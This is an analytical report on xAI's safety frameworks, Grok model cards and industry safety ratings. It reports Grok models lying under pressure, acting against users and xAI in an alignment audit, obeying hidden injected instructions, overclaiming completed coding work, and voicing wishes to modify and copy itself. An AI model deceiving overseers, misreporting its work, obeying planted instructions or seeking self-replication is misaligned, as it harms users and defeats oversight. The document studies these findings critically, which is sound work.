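Critics had found fault with both of the old limits, which is a respectable reason for dropping them, but xAI could have replaced them with better ones. xAI does not explain in the document why it removed them, although California requires a justification for material changes. It may have given the AI Office a fuller version, since the Code calls for measurable tiers.

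xAI says little about harmful manipulation beyond describing it as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. Manipulation is the only one of the four risks without a subsection on tests and safeguards.

The June text also drops xAI's promise to staff. In December xAI wrote that employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework, "with protections from retaliation", and that they had whistleblower protection if they reported an imminent threat to the authorities. The June text lists "employee escalation" among the ways xAI might learn of an incident. It mentions anonymous reporting channels only once, as something that monitoring after a release "may include", and doesn't offer them to staff. Employees keep their legal rights, because California's act still protects those who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers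 to give them an anonymous channel, but the framework doesn't tell them how to object.

### Grok 4.20

xAI published its first model card of the year between the two frameworks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers a model that can work alone or as several cooperating agents. Its opening page follows California's list, with entries on languages, output, intended uses and restrictions. xAI left out the release date, which is also on the list, and noted only that the public could already use the model.

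The card has more on loss of control than any of its predecessors, because xAI ran its first automated alignment audit. The method works roughly like this:

1. Staff write short scenarios that might tempt a model into bad behaviour.
2. An auditing tool, which xAI built on the open-source program Petri, develops each one into a detailed situation in which Grok has tools and a task.
3. The tool puts pressure on Grok to misbehave.
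4. xAI reports how often each kind of bad behaviour appears.

This comes closer to what critics of the MASK limit had wanted than a questionnaire does. The results were mixed:

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27%, on a modified test |
| Acts against the user (audit) | 23% | 14% |
| Acts against xAI (audit) | 12% | 4% |
| Cooperates with misuse when the system prompt encourages it (audit) | 16% | 32% |
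| Carries out malicious tasks with tools (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% |
| Obeys instructions hidden in its material (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% |

Grok 4.20 behaved better by default but was easier to misuse. xAI thinks both changes may have the same cause, which is that the model had become better at following instructions. That would help it stay honest when told to be, but would also make it obey a malicious system prompt. This trade-off is awkward for xAI, which blamed three incidents in 2025 on bad instructions.

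The AgentDojo result is the most worrying, with about one attack in three succeeding. The card compares Grok 4.20 with Grok 4 on honesty, the audit and dangerous knowledge, but its table of AgentHarm and AgentDojo results has no column for Grok 4, so readers would not have noticed the change. Below the table, xAI writes that safety training had "greatly" improved its system's robustness.

xAI used a modified version of the MASK test for Grok 4.20, and the 43% rate it gives for Grok 4 is the same figure it published in August 2025. If that figure comes from the original test, the modification may account for part of the drop in the MASK rate.

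The December framework was still in force in April, but the card mentions neither of the framework's limits. Grok 4.20 was clearly within the dishonesty limit. For restricted biology and chemistry, xAI wrote only that its filter refused "almost all direct requests", which is too vague to compare with the limit of 1 in 20. xAI had given exact figures for Grok 4.1.

xAI deserves credit for other parts of the card. It tested manipulation with a game in which Grok tries to get another model to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, and xAI admitted that the test was very simple. xAI also disclosed that Grok, when asked what it would do if free of all duties, expressed a wish to modify itself, spread copies of itself and explore the universe. Spreading copies of itself is close to the "fitness maximization" that xAI had proposed to measure in its first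 draft framework and then dropped. The disclosure suggests that xAI was not intent on hiding bad news, though such answers are poor evidence of what Grok would do.

Unnamed outsiders tested early versions for weak refusals, deception and scheming, but xAI did not report what they found. xAI also wrote that the model did worse than people at planning genetic cloning experiments, although its own table shows 67% for Grok and 60% for the human baseline.

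### Grok 4.5 and a new kind of card

xAI belonged to SpaceX by the time it published its next model card. The summer's cards carry the name SpaceXAI, a trade name of XAI LLC, and by the autumn xAI was using the name SpaceXSI on its news page. The June framework also names XAI LLC, so the rebranding did not transfer the safety duties to another company.

SpaceX had also bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool, and xAI used data from Cursor to train Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the model went on sale on 8 July. It was aimed more at programmers and office workers than at people who want to chat. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. The card's stated "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities, "to inform where this model is most useful". Its first half covers results on coding, office work, research and search,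 and safety comes after.

The safety half includes some new material. Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of harmful requests in six languages, 0.5% of requests about self-harm and none of those about child sexual abuse. With all safeguards on, it refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries. Those figures would have met the old limit of 1 in 20 if the questions were as hard as the ones xAI had developed with SecureBio.

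xAI also measured whether the model claims to have done work that it hasn't, such as edits or repairs to code. Its reports were honest 84% of the time, against 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. This is a very practical test of honesty for a coding agent, and xAI put it in the chapter on coding ability.

The safety document for Grok 4.5 omits the alignment audit, AgentHarm, AgentDojo and the manipulation test. xAI describes the model as "highly agentic", so hijacking matters more for it than for earlier models. The last published figure for hijacking was 33%. Manipulation had become one of the four main risks in xAI's framework only two weeks earlier.

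To measure honesty under pressure, xAI introduced "MASK-Rectified", a version of MASK that doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a fair response to the objection that models treat MASK's prompts as requests for fiction. Grok 4.5 lied 0.67% of the time on this version. But nearly every MASK question gives the model a role, so the result depends heavily on which answers the grader treats as role-play. xAI gave no rectified score for an older Grok and no ordinary score for the new one, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall from 27% reflects a more honest model. xAI also said the rate was now "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

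xAI calls Grok 4.5's knowledge of biology "solid but sub-threshold" and says the model would give limited help to someone already trained, but it doesn't state a threshold. The model scored 65.5% on the virology test, about three times the experts' score. The only limit xAI appears to have suggested for this test is the example in the February 2025 draft, which was far lower than the model's score.

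### Corrections

xAI revised the card on 20 July without listing the changes. In the original, it described the scores on hazardous biology and chemistry (90.9% and 87.3%) as measured with safeguards on. The later version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has the same scores and describes them as measured with safeguards off. The difference matters a great deal. With safeguards off, 90.9% shows what the model knows, whereas with safeguards on it would mean that they had hardly blocked anything. The new description is more plausible, and a reader who had only the first version would have been badly misled.

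The revision also fixed an unfair comparison. The original chart of hacking ability showed Opus 4.8 at 0.0%, with a note that it had refused to take part. xAI replaced this with 78.1%, from Anthropic's own tests without safeguards, which left Grok 4.5 only slightly ahead at 80.4%. But xAI also introduced a new mistake by listing 40.7% and 38.4% under a web research test, when those are the scores from a database test on the previous page. These mistakes seem to come from a lack of time to check the document, not from an attempt to conceal anything.

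xAI handled the next card better. xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and the model's card both carry the date 12 August. Five days later the company issued a revision, this time with a list of changes, among them corrected results for hacking requests, self-harm and MASK. It did not print the old figures, so the list shows that the results were wrong but not by how much, or in which direction.

### Grok 4.6

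SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same stated purpose as the July card and, usefully, gives results for both models:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT), safeguards off | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Hazardous knowledge of hacking (WMDP-Cyber) | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| Harmful or dual-use hacking requests answered | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Standard attacks on the safeguards that succeed | 0.73% | 0.04% |
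| Attacks from the public StrongREJECT test that succeed | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures on self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lies under pressure (MASK-Rectified) | 0.67% | 1.90% |

xAI's summary is that Grok 4.6 "generally refuses more reliably", which is true of most of its refusal tests. The model did slightly worse on self-harm and honesty, and on one of the two sets of attacks that both models faced. All of these rates are low. The audit and the hijacking test did not return, and xAI also dropped a test of political slant, on which Grok 4.5 had shown bias 20.4% of the time.

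In the chapter on biology, xAI writes that Grok 4.6 scores below the "FAIF safety thresholds" and that the framework defines them. The public framework from June doesn't define them, so readers can't check the claim. The thresholds are either in a version that only regulators can read or don't exist in any definite form.

The card's chapter on research ability describes an experiment that also bears on safety. xAI told an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up its own chat service. In five hours the model worked through 297 ideas and submitted seven code changes, three of which are now live for users. They raised speed by 1% to 3%. xAI presents the experiment purely as an achievement, though the company did require the model to verify its gains. Letting a model edit the system it runs on is the kind of internal use that California wants companies to assess, but the card contains nothing on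 how xAI supervised the model.

LatchBio, a biology software company, tested whether models refuse dangerous requests disguised as ordinary research while still helping with routine work. The version of Grok 4.6 in service at the time got the best combined score of any model LatchBio had tried, significantly better than earlier versions. xAI reported on 1 September that Grok was the only system to score above 50% on both halves of the test.

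In xAI's card, Grok 4.6 caught 100% of dangerous biology queries, so xAI's questions must have been much easier to recognise than LatchBio's. If the safeguards improved after the launch, the card no longer fully describes the product.

### From launch to card

xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* web page that it publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models. It has published these cards much more quickly since Grok 4.

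| Model | Launch | Card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.20 | Before the card; date not given in it | 7 April 2026 | Unclear |
| Grok 4.3 | By July 2026 | None apparent | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

By July 2026 the law no longer allowed even a six-day delay. If the card of 14 July was the first document with the required information, xAI broke California's rule on release reports. xAI might argue that its launch announcement was enough, since the act doesn't prescribe a format, but the announcement would have needed a summary of the risk assessments. The earlier trial at SpaceX and Tesla is easier to defend, because the act exempts access given mainly for testing. European officials may have received their own report on time.

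Grok 4.3 seems to have no card of its own, although xAI used it as a point of comparison in both summer cards. xAI could argue that Grok 4.3 was a minor update of Grok 4.20, in which case California would require a report only if the changes were substantial.

Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September, with a new base model. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports xAI's claim that the model set records for blocking malicious requests on LatchBio's test and on HackerBench. The HackerBench record is weaker evidence because xAI made the test. Deutscher does not mention a model card. Grok 4.7 can divide a job among several agents that work in parallel, but neither summer card gave a hijacking rate for a single agent.

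## How xAI compares with other AI companies

Several groups have scored AI companies on different criteria. Most place xAI near the bottom, but one places it among the leaders.

### Methods and scores

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, published its first ratings in October 2024. xAI came last of six companies, with 0 out of 5, according to *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024). xAI had no safety framework at the time.

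SaferAI now scores only these safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion. A company that writes "may" gets less credit than one that writes "will".

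For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. Their evidence included published documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey the institute sent to each company. The overall score is an average on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models helps run, covers 13 companies. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators on subjects from training data to rules for users. The study of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues does not give a figure for xAI.

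| Assessment | Date | xAI | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | July 2025 | 1.23 (D), fourth of 7 | Anthropic, 2.64 | DeepSeek, 0.37 |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | 0.65 (F), seventh of 9 | Anthropic, 2.66 | Mistral, 0.33 |
| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | 16%, joint eighth of 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Stanford CRFM | December 2025 | 14 out of 100, joint last of 13 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
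| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Not scored | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |

### Why xAI scored as it did

SaferAI's 16% score for xAI is an average of four parts. xAI got 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind, and 21% for analysing them, the same as Anthropic. Only Meta scored higher on the group of criteria for working out how a risk could turn into harm. But xAI got 16% for governance and 5% for treating risks, the lowest of the twelve companies. Its framework described the route to a biological weapon in more detail than most, but committed the company to very little action.

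SaferAI gave xAI's draft framework 18% in July 2025. xAI published the final version in August, but the score did not rise. Other companies also scored low. The median was 18%, and Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company matching the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach only 51%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after xAI had replaced its framework.

The Future of Life Institute's grades tell a less flattering story. xAI slipped from 1.23 to 1.17 in the institute's December 2025 index and then to 0.65. Between the two July editions it lost more than a full grade in three areas:

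- governance, from C− to F
- information sharing, from C+ to D
- current harms, from D+ to F

Its grade for risk assessment rose from F to D−, probably because it had begun to publish test results.

The F for current harms is due in large part to Grok's sexualised images, which the reviewers mentioned, so it reflects what happened to people more than what xAI wrote. The fall in information sharing is harder to interpret. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey, and answering it is one of the ten indicators in that area. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. A company could decline to do both and still be open about its products.

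The panel worked from evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it saw neither xAI's June framework nor the summer's model cards. Its main complaint about the thresholds was that "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions", which fairly describes how xAI handled Grok Code Fast 1. The June framework only partly addresses this complaint, because it has a firmer rule on releases but no published thresholds.

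Stanford's score of 14 is for Grok 3, for which xAI never published a model card. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI one point on the first 26 indicators, which cover data, computing power and energy. xAI earned it by disclosing that it trained the model on its own computers. Its claim that Grok 3 had used ten times the computing power of earlier models earned no points because xAI didn't give an amount.

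xAI did not send Stanford a report on itself, so the researchers collected the information. They had to do the same for Anthropic, which still came second among the six companies that have appeared in every edition. Declining to take part can't explain a score as low as xAI's.

A high score on this index doesn't prove that a company is safe, though. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists ten of its 100 indicators under risks and the measures against them. Many of the others cover topics such as water use, data workers' pay and the largest business customers.

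### A contrary result

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) puts xAI among the leaders, at about 80%, together with Microsoft and Anthropic. Like Stanford's study, it is based on public documentation, and the two were published in the same month.

Their program searched the web for information on each of 23 topics, and three language models voted on whether that information was detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Safety tests and critical risks accounted for 45% of the marks, giving safety much more weight than in Stanford's index.

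Two differences probably explain most of the gap. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents that included the card for Grok 4.1, whereas Stanford scored Grok 3, so they had much more material from xAI to assess. The program also gave credit for reporting a result, however bad, so a dishonesty rate of 49% scores as well as one of 5% if the company describes both in detail. That makes sense as a measure of openness, and xAI did report some embarrassing figures in its 2025 cards, but the score is easy to misread as a good mark for safety.

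### What documents leave out

Stelling and colleagues admit that their scores could be too low for a company that does careful work but writes little about it, and too high for one that promises a great deal and doesn't do it. They give xAI as an example of the latter, because it released Grok 4 without a model card. They also give companies credit for having a threshold or an auditor without judging whether the threshold is sensible or the auditor competent.

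Grok 4 may illustrate the first case too, since a score based on published documents would not have credited xAI until August for any tests it ran before the launch. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a similar limit. It can't verify what companies report, and it doesn't grade how well they protect their models' weights because they disclose so little about it.

A framework's score also applies to only one version of its text. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and compared each change with the company's account of it. Of the 19 revisions in the wider collection, only four came with no account, and all four were xAI's.

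| xAI's revision | Commitments weakened or removed | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Excluding additions, xAI weakened or removed 43 of the 66 commitments it changed, or 65%. The share across all twelve revisions was 75%, so xAI's rivals loosened their commitments at least as often. Anthropic weakened or removed 56 commitments in its largest revision. The rivals also explained their changes poorly. By the stricter of Zhu's two measures, a reader of their announcements would have missed 64% of the changes.

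xAI stands out for its silence, then, and not for the direction of its changes. The counts come with a caveat, because Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding and no second person checked Zhu's decisions independently. The finding that xAI published no account doesn't depend on the coding.

### Late reports at OpenAI and Google

Companies ahead of xAI have also released models without a safety report. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying users on 25 March 2025, and to everyone a few days later. Google published the model card about three weeks later, in mid-April. The card was short and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google had called the first release experimental, an excuse much like the beta label on Grok 3.

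OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it. The company said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. Two days later OpenAI released o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, and published its system card the same day. In May it put some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a public web page.

Both cases weaken the claim that xAI broke a rule every other company followed. Google and OpenAI had promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models, and xAI had not. Even so, xAI's omissions were larger. It took twice as long to publish a model card for Grok 4 as Google took for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it never published one for Grok 3. xAI also could not use OpenAI's excuse, because it had introduced Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world.

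### Capability and delay at each Grok release

xAI was already near the front of the field when it was publishing no safety reports. The ranks below come from Artificial Analysis and from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

| Model | Launch | Independent rank around launch | Wait for a safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | None known; behind GPT-4 on xAI's own figures | None, but the card was a technical summary |
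| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Joint second (Arena) | No report apparent |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | First (Arena) | No report apparent |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | First (Artificial Analysis) | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | First (Arena) | None |
| Grok 4.20 | By April 2026 | Not known | Unclear |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Not known | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Not known | None |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | Not known | Unclear |

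xAI did publish documentation faster after it caught up with its competitors, but not immediately. Only four of these launches have a known independent rank, and xAI was first or second at each. Over those four launches, it went from publishing no model card to publishing one on launch day. Its rank hardly changed, so rank can't explain such a large change in documentation.

In the summer of 2025, critics also spent weeks on Grok 4's missing model card, xAI finished its framework, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. California's law took effect in January 2026. Any of these could have pushed xAI to publish sooner, but one company's record isn't enough to separate their effects.

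xAI published its summer 2026 model cards more quickly, but they left out important tests that the Grok 4.20 card had included.

There is some reason to doubt the rankings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Arena from Grok 4.1 within a day. People also tend to vote for answers they like, which may have helped Grok 4.1 because it was more sycophantic. Grok 4 did much better on tests than with users.

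### Whether stronger companies score better

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest models and also hold the first three places on the Future of Life Institute's safety index. If the panel had ranked the nine companies at random, those three would fill the top places only once in 84 tries. This is suggestive, but a pattern noticed after seeing the results is weaker evidence than one predicted beforehand. The leaders also have more researchers, which may have raised their scores because the panel gave credit for published safety research.

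Stanford's index doesn't show this pattern. IBM leads by a wide margin although it doesn't compete at the frontier, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose far more than those that also serve consumers. Google, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero on basic information about their models. SaferAI's results partly fit the pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but G42, an Emirati company, comes third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which may partly explain its high rank.

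Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Companies that signed the White House commitments early did better than those that signed later. Membership in the Forum may have improved members' conduct, or careful companies may have been more willing to join.

The institute's grades correlate with company age as well as they do with capability. The three companies with an F, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023 and are the youngest in the index. This pattern is consistent with late entrants cutting safety work to save time, but young companies also have smaller safety teams and less published research, whatever their motives.

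Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* argues that openness depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives. Companies in the same market differ widely in how open they are, which supports this view. But the view explains changes over time less well, such as why xAI began to publish model cards when it did.

With so few companies, xAI's rank also depends on which ones the institute includes. xAI would have come last in the 2026 index without DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute kept DeepSeek although the company no longer had a model in the top ten, and it included Mistral because it wanted at least one company from Europe.

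## Catch-up pressure, founder preference or opposition to caution

xAI's low ratings are what one would expect from a company in a hurry. They would also suit a company whose owner dislikes restrictions, or one that thinks its rivals' precautions are pointless. The record can separate these explanations only where they predict different things.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Catch-up pressure | Founder preference | Opposition to caution |
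|---|---|---|---|
| What xAI leaves out | Work that takes time, such as testing | Whatever gets in the way of what Musk wants | Safeguards in general, even free ones |
| Direction of mistakes | None | Towards Musk's views | Towards fewer restrictions |
| Who decides | Managers with a deadline | Musk, sometimes over the heads of staff | The company, as a policy |
| Reasons people give | Not enough time | Musk asked for it | Safeguards are useless or harmful |
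| After xAI catches up | The omissions fade | No change unless Musk changes his mind | No change unless the law requires it |

Precautions that require almost no time or money are the best test of these explanations. A company short of time would still adopt them, and so would an owner with no opinion on the subject. If xAI refused one, somebody probably objected to the precaution itself.

The explanations overlap, though. Musk controls xAI, so if he rejects safeguards on principle, his preference and the company's policy are the same thing. A company's leaders can also believe they are behind when it ranks first, so it is hard to say when catch-up pressure should have faded.

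### Musk's warnings and his idea of safety

Judging by his public statements, Musk is an unlikely opponent of caution. He has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter regulation, as Nolan noted when reporting on Grok 4's missing system card. In 2017 he wrote on Twitter that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea" (Fortune, 2023). According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he presented his new company, xAI, as a safer alternative to OpenAI.

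Musk was still warning about AI in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and said that AI could cause human extinction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call on 12 September. The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

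Statements like these are easy to make, and xAI's conduct doesn't match them well. In June Musk had announced plans for a new model every month, and xAI released Grok 4.7 nine days after he endorsed a slowdown. That doesn't prove he was insincere. xAI must have finished most of the work on Grok 4.7 by then. A company that slows down alone also falls behind, so Musk may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Izaguirre (2026) notes in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that a coordinated slowdown faces several obstacles.

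Musk's support for regulation is selective. xAI sued over California's law on training data and signed only the safety chapter of the EU's three-chapter Code of Practice, as one would expect from a company that takes catastrophic risks seriously but dislikes other kinds of rules.

Musk also has his own theory of what makes AI dangerous. He argued in 2023 that a "politically correct" AI would be, and Nolan reported in February 2025 on his attacks on OpenAI over "woke AI" and his promise that Grok would give unfiltered answers. On this theory, a chatbot that hides unwelcome facts has learned to deceive people, so training it to seek the truth makes it safer. Basenor's *Elon Musk on Grok AI Safety*, a retailer's blog post, describes a later remark in the same spirit. Musk wrote that xAI keeps "honest versions" of Grok and gets rid of "bad transformers", which he jokingly called "Decepticons",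 after the villains of the *Transformers* films. (A transformer is also the type of neural network behind most language models.)

Part of this theory is sound. An AI that lies to the people in charge of it is hard to control, and safety researchers elsewhere worry about deception for the same reason. But if xAI had acted on the theory, it would have been strictest about honesty, and in 2025 it was lax. It set a loose limit on dishonesty, released two models that exceeded that limit, and left a quick fix out of Grok 4 Fast's prompt. The honesty scores improved in 2026, but xAI had also changed the test. Musk's belief in truth-seeking explains his complaints about Grok's politics much better than it explains how xAI handled dishonesty.

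### Speed and safety staff

xAI has never hidden how much it values speed. By February 2026 half of its founders had left, and Musk wrote that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Among those who left was Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counts two founders and at least six other researchers who went within a few weeks.

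Other senior people also left xAI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that xAI had apparently paused Macrohard, its project to build an agent that could do any office job, because the project's leader had quit weeks after taking over. Musk told staff that some people are better suited to the early stage of a venture than to the later ones.

Losing people at this rate can damage safety work even if nobody intends it. A limit in a policy is of little use if the people who chose it have left and nobody remembers to check it. The turnover might partly explain why xAI replaced most of its framework in June 2026 without saying what was wrong with the old one.

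The safety staff seems to have been small to begin with. Devin Kim, a former engineer who is suing xAI, told New York City Council in October 2026 that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training during his time there, from 2024 to September 2025, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, and it may leave out people who built filters or ran tests. Three would still be low for a company that said it had the most intelligent model in the world. xAI was spending so much on computing power that money can't have been the obstacle.

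In February 2026, former employees told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. In a reply that gave MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) its title, Musk dismissed separate safety departments as "fake" and pointed out that Tesla and SpaceX had none.

He is partly right. A department with no power over releases can reassure outsiders without making anything safer, and engineers who answer for the safety of their own work can't leave it to somebody else. But a job that belongs to everyone is easy to put off, and somebody has to find the time to run a virology test and write up the result. SpaceX is also a disputed example. According to Claims Journal, Reuters documented in 2023 at least 600 previously unreported injuries among the company's workers, which some employees blamed on a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record, and workplace injuries are a separate matter from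 rocket reliability.

### What former employees said

The people who spoke to The Verge had recently left xAI and did not give their names. One said many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and the lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in the image model or the chatbot. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes the same person as saying that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him".

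This is the most direct evidence that xAI rejected safeguards on principle, but it has weaknesses. The source is anonymous, is describing what Musk thinks, and hedges with "in a sense". "Zero safety" can't be literally true, because xAI had been filtering questions about weapons since the previous summer and had published refusal tests in November. The remark also came a few weeks after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, when anyone leaving xAI had a reason to distance themselves from it. Still, Musk's own comments about "fake" departments and political correctness are much as one would expect if the source was right.

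Comments from the same former employees also support the other two explanations. The Decoder reports a common complaint that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had shipped nothing fundamentally new compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. It also quotes the remark, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

If many employees felt that way, founder preference could work without the founder's knowledge, as Babuschkin's account of the February edit suggests.

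### Devin Kim's lawsuit and testimony

Kim has given the most detailed account under his own name. He joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on research tools for Grok. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned share sale, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that the company was failing to put safety first. He alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present safety findings to xAI's leaders.

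No court had tested these allegations at the time of the reports. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to Reuters when Kim sued.

Kim mainly blames Ba. Kim's lawyers claim that Musk had directed the company to follow the law and set up safety processes, and that Ba ignored him. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) relays allegations that Ba tried to avoid safety testing that the EU required for Grok Code 1, and would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse. Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, summarises the charge as putting rapid development and advanced capabilities ahead of safety.

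If this is accurate, it supports catch-up pressure and weakens founder preference, at least as an explanation for the missing tests. But Kim has a reason to tell the story this way, since it helps his case if he was carrying out the owner's wishes when his manager dismissed him. The claim about EU testing is also hard to reconcile with what xAI published in August 2025. Its card for Grok Code Fast 1, presumably the same model, included a dishonesty score that exceeded xAI's own limit. Either Ba did not get his way, or the argument was about other tests.

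Kim told the council on 16 October that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. According to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, he testified that his boss had called ensuring AI safety "useless" and had said that AI "will kill us all anyway". He also said that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features.

Kang doesn't name the boss, but the supervisor in the lawsuit is Ba. If Ba made the remark and meant it, he was giving a reason for doing without safeguards, though an odd one. A person who expects AI to kill everyone may see no point in trying, which is different from wanting fewer restrictions because you think of safety as censorship. The remark could also have been a grim joke.

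xAI's witness at the hearing, a senior manager for government affairs named Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed the witness was lying. It would be surprising if someone in that job had missed a lawsuit that had been in the news since June, but Kang reports no proof of Menin's accusation.

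Shortly before he sued, Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with AI's dangers, so he has a professional stake in the argument as well as a financial one. But the centre is not obviously hostile to xAI, since one of its directors, Dan Hendrycks, has advised the company and defended its testing of Grok 4.

Ba's departure in February 2026 offers a rough check on Kim's account. If Ba was the main obstacle, safety work should have improved after he left. At first it did, with an alignment audit in April and a rule in June that made evaluation a condition of release. But Ba can't have been responsible for the June framework dropping both numerical limits, or for the audit disappearing from xAI's model cards by July.

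### The record, one item at a time

xAI's draft framework left out limits, and the company missed its deadline, both of which look like the result of having too little time. Filling in the numbers was a small job, though, so xAI was more likely reluctant to commit to them. A company with plenty of time could have been reluctant too.

**The edits of February and May 2025.** Haste explains why nobody tested these edits before they went live, but not why both favored Musk or his views. No unapproved edit in the opposite direction seems to have come to light, although two cases are not many and reporters look harder for edits that flatter Musk than for others.

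Before Grok's antisemitic posts, Musk had spent weeks complaining about its politics and, by his own account, had worked on the system prompt for several hours. This bypassed the staff whose job it is, as founder preference predicts. The retired instructions that xAI blamed also match his preferences, since they included a line about not fearing to offend the "politically correct". The instructions went live by accident, which points to carelessness, and nothing suggests that Musk wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

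Grok 4 launched without a model card. Hendrycks mentioned tests of the model but didn't say how complete they were. If they were complete at launch, withholding the results saved very little time, and somebody was probably reluctant to publish them. If xAI was still testing in July, haste explains both the missing card and the late filters.

**The models over the honesty limit.** The release of Grok Code Fast 1 fits catch-up pressure, because holding it back for retraining would have taken time. Catch-up pressure doesn't explain why xAI left the fix out of Grok 4 Fast's prompt, and Musk's stated love of truth explains it even less. Opposition to caution would predict the omission, but hardly that xAI would test the fix, publish the improvement and recommend the fix to some developers.

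**The image feature.** A company in a hurry might well launch an image feature like Grok's without testing it, but the delay before the first restriction needs another explanation. xAI evidently valued the feature enough to keep it running while the complaints came in. That would make equal sense if Musk regards restrictions as censorship or if the feature was popular.

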